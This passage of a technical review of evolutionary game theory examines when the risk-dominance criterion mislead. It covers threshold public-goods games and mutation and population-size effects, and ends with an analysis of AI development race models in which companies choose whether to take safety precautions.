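In this model, a contribution changes the outcome only when exactly M-1 co-players contribute, one short of the required number. Cooperators therefore do better than defectors if r times the probability of that event exceeds c. With N = 6, M = 3 and c = 0.1 in a large population, if failure always leads to disaster, the tipping point is about 12 per cent cooperators and the stable mixture has about 74 per cent. If the risk is 50 per cent, these shares are 20 and 63 per cent. If the risk is below about 29 per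 cent, cooperation dies out from any starting share.

Santos and Pacheco calculated how long a population of 50 spends at each share of cooperators, with β = 5 and a 1 per cent chance of random behaviour (mutation) at each revision. At high risk, cooperators were in the majority most of the time wherever the population started, because chance could carry it past the tipping point. This mutation rate is far outside the small-mutation limit, in which a population jumps between two uniform states, so the result describes a population that stays mixed.

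They also compared groups of 4, 8, 12, 24 and 48 players at c/r = 0.1. In one version, two contributors were enough for every group size, and in the other, half the group had to contribute. Small groups had the highest share of cooperators in both. Fontanari (2024), in *Cooperation in the face of crisis*, similarly finds that larger groups tend to undermine cooperation in a threshold game with an uncertain disaster, while higher risk promotes it.

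### Three ways to enlarge a group

A larger group may need the same number of cooperators, the same proportion, or everyone to cooperate. The table compares these three cases in a large population, using Santos and Pacheco's ratio of cost to risk, which makes the benefit ten times the cost. Each cell gives the tipping point, followed by the stable mixture if there is one.

| Group size | Two needed | Half needed | All needed | Risk-dominant in all three cases |
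|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04; 0.80 | 0.04; 0.80 | 0.46 | Cooperation |
| 8 | 0.02; 0.43 | 0.19; 0.70 | 0.72 | Cooperation |
| 12 | 0.01; 0.29 | 0.27; 0.65 | 0.81 | Defection |
| 24 | 0.005; 0.15 | 0.38; 0.58 | 0.90 | Defection |

When two cooperators are always enough, a larger group lowers the tipping point, since two are easier to find among 24 people than among four. When half or all of the group must cooperate, the tipping point rises. The criterion for risk dominance is the same in all three columns, and it switches from cooperation to defection once the group has more than ten members. A larger group can therefore make cooperation easier to start and, at the same time, no longer risk-dominant. (Where two or half are enough, the population tends to settle in the mixture, which limits what a comparison of the two uniform states can predict.)

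Group size also affects the mixtures differently depending on how many cooperators are needed. If two are needed, a mixture exists in groups of any size at this ratio of cost to benefit. If half the group is needed, one contribution is less likely to decide the outcome as the group grows. Beyond about 64 players, that probability is too low to justify the cost at any share of cooperators, and cooperation dies out from every starting point.

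The share of cooperators can understate how often larger groups succeed. When two contributors suffice, the stable share falls from 80 per cent in groups of four to 15 per cent in groups of 24, but the average number of cooperators per group rises slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6. At these shares, 97 per cent of groups of four and 89 per cent of groups of 24 reach their target, since most of the additional members do not need to contribute. When half the group must contribute, the success rate falls a little further, to 85 per cent.

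Part of the decline Santos and Pacheco report also comes from keeping the population at 50. A group of 48 then includes almost everyone, and the threshold for risk dominance rises from 48 to 1,176 times the cost. Their comparison therefore combines the effects of adding players and of the group taking up more of the population.

An extended version of the model used groups of different sizes, averaging seven members, on a network of 500 individuals where a few had many connections and belonged to many groups. When every group needed three contributors, this variation in group size slightly enlarged the cooperative basin and noticeably raised the stable share of cooperators. Large groups reach a fixed target easily, so the well-connected individuals at their centres do well, and when these individuals cooperate, members of small groups copy them. The benefit to cooperation was smaller when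 the required number of contributors rose in proportion to group size.

From these results, Santos and Pacheco suggest that several regional climate agreements may work better than one global agreement. Their model assumes that four players who reach their target remove the same risk for each member as 48 players who reach theirs. If a group half the size could remove only half the risk, both the benefit to each member and the bar N·c would fall by half, and in a large population the smaller group would have no advantage under the criterion. The predicted advantage of regional agreements therefore applies only to dangers that a region can largely avert by itself, such as local flooding, and not to those that depend on worldwide emissions.

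## When does comparing two uniform populations mislead?

The invasion criterion is informative if the population spends nearly all its time in the two uniform states and moves between them often enough for long-run averages to matter. Either condition can fail. The sum rule also assumes a particular way of copying, randomly formed groups and only two strategies. Changing any of these assumptions usually changes the rule.

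### A stable mixture between the uniform states

Suppose groups of five need three cooperators. Each cooperator pays 0.1, and every member gains 0.45 if at least three cooperate. As the number of other cooperators rises from zero to four, the gains from switching to cooperation are -0.1, -0.1, +0.35, -0.1 and -0.1. They add up to -0.05, so defection is risk-dominant in a large population. Equivalently, full cooperation gives each player a benefit of 0.45, which is less than N·c = 0.5.

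A contribution decides the outcome only if exactly two of the four co-players cooperate. When a share x of a large population cooperates, a cooperator's expected advantage over a defector is therefore

0.45·6x²(1-x)² - 0.1.

This is zero when x(1-x) is about 0.192, which happens at x = 0.26 and x = 0.74. The first value is a tipping point and the second is a stable mixture. Universal cooperation is not an equilibrium.

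The criterion adds up the advantage of cooperation all the way from universal defection to universal cooperation. To compare universal defection with the mixture, the sum must stop at the mixture. In a large population, the sum up to a share y is proportional to the area under the advantage curve,

I(y) = 2.7·(y³/3 - y⁴/2 + y⁵/5) - 0.1·y.

This area is about -0.016 at the tipping point, rises to about +0.006 at the mixture (0.74), and falls to -0.010 at universal cooperation. The criterion uses only the last value, which is negative, so it selects defection. But the positive value at the mixture means that the mixture does better than universal defection in the same kind of comparison.

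Mutation determines whether this matters. In the long run, a population moves from i to i+1 cooperators exactly as often as it moves back, so the ratio of the times it spends in neighbouring states depends only on the probabilities of these two steps. Multiplying these ratios, starting from universal defection, shows that the time spent near a share y is roughly proportional to

μ · exp(β·Z·I(y)),

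where μ is the mutation rate, the probability that an individual switches strategy at random instead of copying. The factor μ appears because only a mutation can take the population out of universal defection. If μ approaches zero while Z stays fixed, the mixture loses. If μ is small but fixed, the exponential outweighs it once the population is large enough.

With 1,000 individuals and β = 1, the two-state formula predicts universal defection more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The full calculation gives the same answer only if the mutation rate is below about four in a million. At one in 10,000, the population spends more than 95 per cent of its time around the mixture. With 2,000 individuals, the mutation rate would have to be below about nine in a billion for defection to prevail.

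In this five-player game, the mixture exists if the benefit exceeds about 2.7c, and a large population favours it over universal defection if the benefit exceeds about 4.2c. The criterion predicts cooperation only above 5c. Even then its prediction is wrong, because the population settles near 76 per cent cooperators instead of 100.

Selection in a small population may not favour a mixture that exists in the infinite model. In the example, the payoff sum up to the mixture is positive only if the population has more than about 50 members. *Solving the collective-risk social dilemma with risky assets in well-mixed and structured* (2014) models cooperation to avert a possible disaster, using the same group size and required number in a population of 50. In its basic version, defectors prevail most of the time, especially when the risk of disaster is low.

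### How long the predicted state takes to arrive

A strategy can be overwhelmingly favoured in the long run and still take too long to appear. The table shows how the prediction and the waiting time change with population size in the earlier five-player all-or-nothing game with c = 1, v = 8 and β = 0.1, assuming mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions.

| Population size | Predicted share of time at universal cooperation | Average number of cooperating mutants until one takes over |
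|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62% | 37 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 4,000 |
| 200 | Over 99.99% | 640,000 |
| 500 | Over 99.99% | 1.6 trillion |

If one cooperating mutant appeared each year, a population of 20 defectors would switch to cooperation after a few decades, while a population of 500 would take far longer than the age of the universe. Defectors invade cooperators even more rarely, which is why the predicted share of cooperation is so high. Over any observable period, the starting state predicts a population's behavior better than the criterion does.

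A successful takeover is quick, but the wait for one is long because nearly all attempts fail. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring studied how long takeovers last in two-player games. When payoffs have no effect, a successful takeover by a single mutant needs Z(Z-1) steps on average, or about 250,000 in a population of 500. For coordination games in large populations, a successful takeover needs fewer steps, but its probability shrinks exponentially as the population grows. Antal and Scheuring also proved that successful takeovers by A and by B last equally long on average, even if one strategy succeeds far more often. Fixation times therefore can't reverse a comparison of invasion probabilities.

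In games with a stable mixture, takeover is slow. A mutant's strategy may easily reach the mixture and then stay there for a time that grows exponentially with population size. Antal and Scheuring show that such a mutant can still have a sizeable probability of fixation in a very large population, because the formula includes every eventual takeover, however late.

Fontanari measured how long cooperators survive in simulations of a threshold game with an uncertain disaster. Without mutation, they eventually died out. But when the risk of disaster was high, their half-life grew exponentially with population size, so a large population would look like a permanent mixture. At low risk, it shrank exponentially as the population grew.

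The worked example with three required cooperators has the same problem in the other direction. With 1,000 individuals and a mutation rate of one in 10,000, the mixture is strongly favoured in the long run, but a population that starts with everyone defecting needs billions of revisions per individual to reach it, which would take millions of years if everyone reconsidered once a day. The calculation that corrects the criterion's long-run prediction therefore may not describe what happens first either.

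Wu and colleagues examined a mutant whose advantage falls from a positive value to zero as its strategy becomes common. Under weak selection, a successful takeover by this mutant takes slightly longer than one by a neutral mutant, despite its advantage. They call this stochastic slowdown and find that it is stronger in games with more players.

### How rare mutations must be

The earlier rule of thumb that the mutation rate must be far below 1/Z² comes from the roughly Z² steps a neutral takeover needs. But most mutants disappear much sooner. *How small are small mutation rates?* (2011) proves that in two-player games without a stable mixture, a rate well below 1/(Z·ln Z) is sufficient. For a population of 100, 1/(Z·ln Z) is about one in 460, while 1/Z² is one in 10,000.

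If selection intensity stays fixed as the population grows, the comparison is reliable for two-player games with a stable mixture only when the mutation rate is below the order of e^(-Z)/√Z. With 100 individuals, that is about 4 in 10^45, a lower error rate than any plausible population has when learning or reproducing. If selection instead weakens as the population grows, so that β·Z stays constant, chance can move the population out of the mixture within a reasonable time, and the bound for games without a mixture applies to all two-player games.

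More frequent mutations change the equilibria themselves. *Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation* (2015) simulated a population of 2,000 playing the stag hunt with payoffs of 4 and 1 for stag and 3 and 2 for hare. When mutations are rare, the population stays near one uniform state or the other, with a few mutants always present. As mutations become more frequent, the two stable states move closer together until they merge into one. In a second game, one of the stable states disappears suddenly, leaving only the other. Criteria for selecting between equilibria no longer apply once only one stable state remains.

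### Other copying rules

Under the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, the ratio of two payoffs matters instead of their difference. Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, worked out the long-run behaviour of two-player games under this process. In a large population, A wins in a coordination game if

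(a_1·ln a_1 - a_0·ln a_0)/(a_1 - a_0) > (b_1·ln b_1 - b_0·ln b_0)/(b_1 - b_0).

Each side is the logarithm of a strategy's payoff, averaged over all shares of A players from 0 to 1, apart from a constant that cancels.

This condition can select a strategy that is neither payoff-dominant nor risk-dominant by the sum rule. Suppose that a stag hunter gets 2 with a partner and 0.5 alone, while a hare hunter gets 1.5 with another hare hunter and 0.9 with a stag hunter. Stag is payoff-dominant, and its payoffs add up to 2.5 against 2.4 for hare. But the condition selects hare, because its two sides are 1.155 for stag and 1.172 for hare. This happens because reproduction depends on payoff ratios. When stag hunters are rare, a hare hunter is three times as fit as a stag hunter, but when they are common, a stag hunter is only about 2.2 times as fit as a hare hunter. The payoff differences slightly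 favour stag, at 1.1 for stag when stag hunters are common and 1 for hare when they are rare.

For larger groups, the corresponding test is the one under which the background payoff mattered in the earlier five-player example. Molina and Earn (2021) point out that the selection process can also determine whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable in a finite population, because the definition of evolutionary stability there also uses fixation probabilities.

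### Weights for different populations

When selection is weak, one formula covers many ways of copying and many population structures. Wu and colleagues prove that A makes up more than half of the population on average if

Σσ_k·a_k > Σσ_k·b_(N-1-k),

with k running from 0 to N-1. The numbers σ_k are structure coefficients. They depend on who interacts with whom, how individuals update their strategies and how often they mutate, but not on the payoffs of the game. Each coefficient reflects how often a player is in a group with k co-players of its own type. Only their ratios matter, so a game among N players requires N-1 numbers and a two-player game requires one. The proof assumes that the update rule treats the two strategies alike.

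The table applies the formula to five-player games under three sets of assumptions. In the ring, each individual interacts with neighbours, and when someone dies, the neighbours compete to fill the empty place. Under aspiration dynamics, individuals compare their own payoff with a fixed target and are more likely to switch strategies if it falls short, without copying anyone else.

| Population | Coefficients σ_0 to σ_4 | All five needed: cooperation favoured if v exceeds | Three of five needed |
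|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups, imitation, rare mutations | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5c | 5c |
| Large ring, rare mutations | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 3.3c | 2.5c |
| Random groups, aspiration | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 16c | 2.7c |

With unequal coefficients, the intermediate benefits no longer cancel, so the threshold depends on the number of cooperators required. The worked example, with a benefit of 4.5c and three required cooperators, favours defection in the first row and cooperation in the other two. The aspiration weights are the probabilities that apply when co-players choose by coin toss, so the threshold of 16c from the rare-mistakes model appears again.

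Mutation also changes the weights. For three players in random groups under the Moran process, the coefficients for zero, one and two co-players of the same type are σ, 1 and σ, with

σ = (θ+4)/(2θ+4),

where θ is the population size times the mutation rate. If mutations are rare, σ is 1 and all cases count equally. As θ grows, σ falls towards one half, which gives the coin-toss weights of 1, 2 and 1. In the three-player all-or-nothing game, cooperation needs a benefit of 3c at one extreme and 4c at the other. At 3.5c, cooperation is the more common strategy if θ is below 4 and the less common one if θ is above 4. Wu and colleagues note that such a reversal cannot happen in two-player games with two strategies.

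### Relatives and local competitors

In many animal populations, offspring stay near their parents, so individuals often interact with relatives who share their behaviour. *Stochastic stability and the evolution of coordination in spatially structured populations* (Van Cleve and Lehmann, 2013) studies how this affects risky coordination. In its model, each individual inherits a probability of choosing the risky action, and mutations change this probability by small amounts.

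A scaled relatedness coefficient κ, between -1 and 1, measures the combined effect of shared genes and local competition. Selection on a small change in behaviour depends on the change's effect on the individual's own payoff, plus κ times the effect on that payoff if its co-players made the same change. The coefficient is positive when helping relatives outweighs the increased competition from them, and negative when the competition is stronger.

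For two players, if payoffs are small relative to baseline fitness, the risky action A wins in a large population when

(1+κ)·(a_1 - b_0) > (1-κ)·(b_1 - a_0).

At κ = 0, this is the usual condition for risk dominance. In the earlier stag hunt, where stag earns 4 or 0 and hare always earns 3, a_1 - b_0 is 1 and b_1 - a_0 is 3, so stag wins if κ exceeds one half.

Living in small groups is not enough to produce such a high value. Van Cleve and Lehmann give formulas for κ under several life cycles. If one individual dies at a time, payoffs affect fertility and there are many groups of two, κ is about 0.31 when 10 per cent of offspring migrate, and it cannot exceed one third however rarely they migrate. If the whole population reproduces and dies at once, κ is slightly negative for any group structure, because the extra competition among relatives cancels the benefit of living together. κ can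 be close to 1 when whole groups split and replace one another and few individuals migrate.

Comparing uniform states can also mislead in their many-player version. A player who takes the risky action gets 2 if everyone else does too and 0.5 if nobody else does. Between these extremes, the payoff falls by the same factor for each co-player who plays safe. Playing safe yields 1.5 if everyone else plays safe and 0.25 if all the others take the risk. Without relatedness, this is a coordination game. With more than two players and κ close to -1, both uniform states become unstable and an intermediate probability of taking the risk is stable. Intense local competition favours individuals who act differently from their neighbours, even in a game whose payoffs reward coordination.

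At κ = 0, they also find cases with five or more players in which the population chooses the payoff-dominant action even though it has the smaller basin of attraction. They describe this as a departure from risk dominance because they define risk dominance by basin size, but it need not be a departure under the invasion definition.

### More than two strategies

With three or more strategies and rare mutations, the population jumps among several uniform states. *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) explains that the reduction to uniform states also holds in structured populations. Calculating the long-run share of time the population spends in each state requires the probability of every jump. If there are d strategies and each mutant is equally likely to play any of the d-1 others, the probability of a jump from U to V after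 a mutation is V's fixation probability in a population of U, divided by d-1. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) uses this procedure. At the long-run shares, called the stationary distribution, jumps into each state balance jumps out of it.

Pairwise comparisons can give the wrong answer even if one strategy is risk-dominant over every other. The table shows hypothetical fixation probabilities.

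| Resident strategy | A mutant takes over | B mutant takes over | C mutant takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| B | 0.2% | – | 0.1% |
| C | 1.0% | 10% | – |

A invades B and C more easily than either invades A. Yet the population spends about 80 per cent of its time at B, 18 per cent at A and 2 per cent at C. When it leaves A, it usually moves to C. From C it is ten times as likely to move to B as to return to A, and it rarely leaves B.

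Some classes of games have shortcuts. Fudenberg and colleagues give a simple rule for large populations playing coordination games with three strategies. *Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2007) identifies conditions under which imitation selects a single equilibrium among any finite number of actions. If neither result applies, the modeller has to calculate the whole stationary distribution.

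If mutations are more frequent, three strategies can be present at once, and payoffs that never occur in a two-strategy contest matter. Gokhale and Traulsen (2011), in *Strategy abundance in evolutionary many-player games with multiple strategies*, analyse a three-player example in which a C player gets 12 when its co-players are one A and one B, and at most 3 in any other group. By the sum rule, B is risk-dominant over both A and C, because a contest between two strategies never includes the group in which C gets 12.

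Under weak selection, their formula confirms that B is the most common strategy when mutations are very rare. With the same payoffs, A becomes the most common once the population size times the mutation rate exceeds 0.2. Above about 0.67, C is the most common and B the least. In a population of 30, as in their simulations, these thresholds correspond to mutation rates of only 0.7 and 2.2 per cent.

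Comparing two uniform populations can also mislead when mutation leaves no stable state near one of them. In a repeated game with three strategies, *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) finds a stable state close to one where everyone defects, but only at mutation rates below about 0.5 per cent.

### Groups that make up much of the population

The exact sum rule accounts for groups that are large relative to the population. But a large group can also eliminate a mixture, and comparing the two uniform states would not reveal this. In the five-player example with three required cooperators, this happens in a population of seven, where cooperators do worse than defectors in every mixed state. In a population of eight, cooperators do better only when there are exactly four of them.

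Molina and Earn (2024), in *Effects of group size and population size on the evolutionary stability*, prove a related result for a snowdrift game, in which contributing is worthwhile when others contribute little. Each player can contribute any amount instead of choosing between two strategies. In many cases, an infinite population has a stable outcome in which players contribute. If groups exceed a critical proportion of a finite population, this outcome disappears and evolution leads to zero contributions. The critical proportion depends on the population size, and the result holds for different selection processes.

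The snowdrift game is not a coordination game, so their result does not test risk dominance directly. But it shows that comparing two uniform populations can mislead even when the population is large, if group size grows with population size. The ratio of group size to population size therefore needs checking before the large-population rule is applied, particularly in models of a few AI companies, where one group may include every competitor.

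## How does the number of competitors change the risk at which safe AI development is selected?

Han and colleagues used the invasion criterion to study companies racing to develop AI. Each company can take safety precautions, or skip them to move faster and risk a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In a race for a prize that can be won soon, the precautions leave the companies better off as a group once this risk passes a level that doesn't depend on how many compete. The level at which imitation favours the precautions does depend on the number of companies, and in the main example it rises from 78 per cent with two to 94 per cent with five.

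### How the race works

A team that takes precautions needs W rounds to finish. The precautions cost it c per round. A team that skips them pays nothing and moves s times as fast, so it needs only W/s rounds. In every round the teams divide a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which tied teams share. (In this model B is a sum of money, not a strategy.)

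The usual values are b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. With these values, two safe teams each earn 1 per round, and two unsafe teams each earn 2. In a mixed pair, the safe team earns 0.6 and the unsafe team earns 2.4.

A team that develops unsafely faces two risks. In each round, it is found out with probability p_fo and earns no market income for that round. Over the whole race, it may also suffer a setback and lose all its earnings, including the prize. The probability of a setback is p_r times the share of rounds in which the team skipped safety precautions.

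Each team is always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe team takes precautions in the first round and continues only as long as all its rivals took them in the previous round. In the simulations, 100 teams meet in random groups of N, copy one another under the Fermi rule and very rarely try a new strategy. They compare average payoffs per round, so a prize B won in W/s rounds counts as sB/W.

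The length of the race determines which payoffs matter. In a short race, B/W is much larger than b, and only the prize matters. In a long race, B/W is much smaller than b, and teams' payoffs come mainly from their income in each round.

### A short race among N teams

If we measure payoffs in units of B/W and count only the prize, a safe team gets 1/N when all its rivals are safe. Otherwise it gets nothing, because an unsafe team finishes first. Unsafe teams share the prize only with each other, so an unsafe team with k safe rivals is one of N-k unsafe teams and has an expected payoff of (1-p_r)·s/(N-k).

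When all teams are safe, each gets 1/N, and when all are unsafe, each expects (1-p_r)·s/N. Safety is therefore collectively better if

p_r > 1 - 1/s.

N cancels because the same number of teams share the prize in both cases.

In the sum rule for large populations, the safe strategy's total is 1/N, since it wins in only one of the N cases. The unsafe strategy's total is (1-p_r)·s·H_N, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. Safety is therefore risk-dominant if

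p_r > 1 - 1/(s·N·H_N).

The table gives these thresholds for s = 1.5, along with the risk above which a lone unsafe team does worse than it would if every team were safe.

| Teams | Safety collectively better above | A lone unsafe team loses by deviating above | Safety risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

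Han and colleagues explain the rise by noting that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. They divide the range of risks into three zones. In the "innovation zone", below the collective threshold, unsafe development is both better for the teams and selected. In the "compliance zone", above the threshold for risk dominance, safe development is both better for the teams and selected. The "dilemma zone" lies between these two, where the teams would be better off developing safely but imitation leads them to develop unsafely. According to this analysis, regulation helps only in the dilemma zone and would destroy value in the innovation zone. Additional competitors widen the dilemma zone and narrow the compliance zone.

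The number of competitors changes the selected outcome only at very high risks. When the risk of a setback, p_r, is below 0.78, unsafe development prevails with two or more teams. With five teams, imitation favours safe development only if p_r is above 0.94. The speed advantage, s, affects the collective threshold much more than the threshold for risk dominance. For five teams, raising s from 1.1 to 3 moves the collective threshold from 0.09 to 0.67, but the risk-dominance threshold only from 0.92 to 0.97.

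Detection doesn't appear in either formula, because a team caught developing unsafely loses that round's income but can still win the prize. Other definitions of risk dominance give higher thresholds for larger groups. Safety has the larger basin of attraction if p_r exceeds 1 - 1/[s·(2^N - 1)], which is again 0.78 for two teams but 0.98 for five. At a risk of 0.95, safe development is risk-dominant among five teams in the invasion sense, but about two thirds of the possible starting shares of safe teams end with every team developing unsafely.

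### Two games inside the dilemma zone

The race is a coordination game only if both uniform outcomes are stable. Universal unsafe development always is (unless p_r is 1), because a safe team with an unsafe rival never wins. Universal safety is stable if a team's share of the prize, 1/N, exceeds the (1-p_r)·s it could expect by breaking ranks, that is, if

p_r > 1 - 1/(s·N).

For five teams, this is the 0.87 in the table. At lower risks, unsafe development pays more whatever the rivals do.

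With five teams, the dilemma zone is therefore a prisoner's dilemma at risks from 0.33 to 0.87 and a coordination game from 0.87 to 0.94, where the worse outcome is risk-dominant. At a risk of 0.6, a team that is certain its four rivals will take precautions expects a payoff of 0.6 if it skips them and 0.2 if it takes them too. At a risk of 0.9, its expected payoff from skipping precautions falls to 0.15, so a credible assurance that its rivals will take precautions would be enough for it to do the same.

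The prisoner's dilemma takes up 75 per cent of the dilemma zone with two teams, 88 per cent with five and 93 per cent with ten, whatever the value of s. So in most of the zone, companies can't escape the dilemma by reassuring one another, and their payoffs have to change.

In the journal version of the paper, Han and colleagues suggest that believing in a race for AI supremacy may be enough to create one. They invoke the Thomas theorem, the idea that a belief can become real through its consequences. This can happen only where the race is a coordination game, since beliefs about rivals make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

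### What happens to the prize

The innovation zone exists only because payoffs are averaged per round. An unsafe industry divides the same prize B as a safe one but reaches it sooner, and a prize reached in two thirds of the time counts as 1.5 times as large. If teams counted their payoff per race instead, each would get B/N when all are safe and (1-p_r)·B/N when all are unsafe, so safety would be collectively better at any positive risk. The threshold for risk dominance would become 1 - 1/(N·H_N), which is 0.67 for two teams and 0.91 for five. Averaging per round suits companies that start a new race as soon as one ends, but it is much less suitable for a race for a single, final prize.

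*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extends the race to between two and five companies, and in its version faster development doesn't shorten the race. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine on average. The company with the most progress wins a prize of 100, and round incomes follow the N-team rule of Han and colleagues with the usual values. Applying the sum rule to the always-safe and always-unsafe strategies in this game gives the following thresholds.

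| Companies | Safety collectively better above | Safety risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

At a risk of 0.9, the highest that Pham and colleagues use, safe development is risk-dominant among two or three companies but not among four or five. The collective threshold also rises with the number of companies in this model, because they divide a fixed market income while each pays the full cost of its own precautions.

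Both versions of the race assume that if the unsafe winner suffers a setback, nobody gets the prize, even if a safe rival is still running. Suppose instead that setbacks are independent and the prize goes to the surviving unsafe teams, or to the safe teams if every unsafe team fails. In the short race with s = 1.5, the collective threshold for two teams is then about 0.58 and the threshold for risk dominance is about 0.59. With five teams, both are about 0.80. More competitors still raise the risk at which safety is selected, but the dilemma zone almost disappears.

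With inheritance, a race between two or five teams is also no longer a coordination game at any level of risk. At intermediate risks, each strategy does better when it is rare, because a patient team among reckless ones often collects the prize after the others have failed. The population would therefore tend towards a mixture. The wide dilemma zone thus depends on whether one team's failure ends the race for everyone. That is plausible if a disaster discredits the technology or leads to a ban, but less plausible if it only ruins the team responsible.

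### The long race and the warning about over-regulation

When the prize is remote, teams compare their round incomes. Without detection, a team in a safe industry earns b/N - c per round, and one in an unsafe industry expects (1-p_r)·b/N. Safety is collectively better if

p_r > N·c/b.

The risk above which safe development is selected rises with the number of teams. With b = 4 and c = 1, four safe teams each earn nothing from a round, and five each lose 0.2. Han and colleagues use b = 6 for their larger races, which puts the threshold at 0.83 for five teams. With six or more teams, no risk is high enough for safe development to be selected.

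Under Han and colleagues' formulas, by contrast, the conditionally safe strategy is risk-dominant over unsafe development if p_r exceeds c/b, for every N. With b = 6, this threshold is 0.17. In a five-team race, conditional safety would therefore spread at risks between 0.17 and 0.83, although the teams would earn more if all of them were unsafe. Han and colleagues base their warning about regulation on this result, arguing that in a long race the dilemma is reversed and policy should encourage risk-taking instead of compliance.

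The warning depends on how the formulas treat setbacks. They multiply an unsafe team's payoff by 1-p_r, its chance of avoiding a setback, but don't do the same for a conditionally safe team, even though that team skips precautions in every round after the first when it has an unsafe rival. Under the model's rule that risk depends on the share of unsafe rounds, it should face almost the same danger. Its expected income in a mixed group would then be (1-p_r)·b/N, the same as an unsafe team's. The two strategies would differ only in groups where everyone is conditionally safe, and conditional safety would be risk-dominant exactly when p_r exceeds N·c/b, which is the collective threshold. The range in which teams are too careful would therefore disappear.

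One possible defence of the exemption makes little sense in a long race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes the risk as depending on the precautions that the winning team omitted. A conditionally safe team loses half a step to an unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up, so it would not win and would escape the risk. In a long race, however, the finish is too far off to affect anyone's behaviour, and the setback threatens income that every team is earning.

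The table compares the thresholds for b = 6, c = 1 and s = 1.5 without detection.

| Teams | Safety collectively better above | Conditional safety risk-dominant above, as published | The same, if it bears the risk | Always safe risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Unconditional safety is selected only at a risk above the collective threshold, because unsafe rivals take part of the market from teams that are always safe. So once conditionally safe teams bear the risk of their own unsafe rounds, the long race tends towards too little safety, as the short race does.

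Detection lowers all these thresholds. For two teams with b = 4, the collective threshold falls from 0.5 without detection to zero when unsafe conduct is detected in about 71 per cent of rounds. Han and colleagues find that less monitoring raises welfare in the zone where teams are too careful, and that an intermediate level of monitoring is best at high risks. This is partly because, in the model, if both teams are caught in the same round, the market income for that round is lost and nobody benefits.

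Welfare in these results is the average payoff of the developers, so it excludes harm to anyone else. Suppose each setback harms outsiders m times as much as it harms the team. This divides both collective thresholds by 1+m, giving (1 - 1/s)/(1+m) in the short race and N·c/[b·(1+m)] in the long one. If outsiders lose as much as the team does, the innovation zone in the short race with s = 1.5 ends at a risk of 17 per cent instead of 33. If they lose nine times as much, it ends at about 3 per cent. In the long race with five teams, even the published formula for conditional safety no longer produces too much caution once outsiders lose four times as much as the team.

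Outsiders may also benefit from getting AI sooner, which would push the thresholds back up, but the formulas leave out these benefits too. They can show when precautions are worthwhile for the industry, but arguing for or against regulation requires estimating what everyone else stands to gain and lose.

### Disasters that reach the rivals

Han and colleagues also analyse a version in which an unsafe team's disaster reduces its safe rivals' payoffs by a fraction γ. In a short race, this changes nothing, because a safe team with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize. In a long race between two teams with b = 4, the threshold for conditional safety rises from 0.25 at γ = 0 to 0.5 at γ = 1, and the threshold for unconditional safety rises from 0.64 to 0.74.

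Unsafe development spreads more easily when it harms more teams, because imitation depends on differences between payoffs, and a disaster that also hits the safe teams makes them less likely to be copied. Han and colleagues count this as a gain in welfare, because at γ = 1 the threshold for conditional safety equals the collective one and teams are no longer too careful. The algebra is the same as when conditionally safe teams bear the risk of their own unsafe rounds, since in both cases their payoff in a mixed group is multiplied by 1-p_r.

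In this version, a disaster at one unsafe team still does not affect the other unsafe teams. Each loses its payoff with probability p_r, however many unsafe rivals it has. The collective threshold therefore does not change, which is why the results appear robust to shared risk.

The result is different if a disaster ruins everyone. If each unsafe team independently causes such a disaster with probability p_r, a group with u unsafe teams avoids disaster with probability (1-p_r)^u. Safety is then collectively better in a short race if p_r exceeds 1 - s^(-1/N). The table gives the results for s = 1.5.

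| Teams | Safety collectively better above | Safety risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

With more competitors, precautions become collectively worthwhile at lower risks, but imitation selects them only at higher risks. This version of the model is closer to the concern about catastrophic AI risks than one with personal setbacks, and it leaves almost no room for an innovation zone.

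Some recent economic models also start from a common hazard, but their firms plan ahead instead of imitating. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the risk of a disaster that hits everyone depends on how far the technological frontier has advanced. When this risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop, which makes this a coordination game. If the firms can't observe one another well, they enter a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to give in.

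Firms that plan may respond to the number of competitors in the same direction as firms that imitate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that more fragmented industries put a larger share of a fixed pool of resources into speed. This supports the qualitative claim that more competition works against safety, but not the factor N·H_N, which comes from the sum rule and how the model divides the prize.

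### A hundred imitators and a handful of companies

The thresholds so far assume a population much larger than the group. The exact condition for the short race is

(1-p_r)·s < (Z-N)/[N·(Z·H_N - 1)].

For groups of five and s = 1.5, the risk must exceed 0.944 in a population of 100 and 0.97 in a population of ten. If the five teams are the whole population, no risk below 1 is enough. Every mixed race then has at least one unsafe team with some chance of the prize, while the safe teams have none, so teams never have a reason to copy a safe team.

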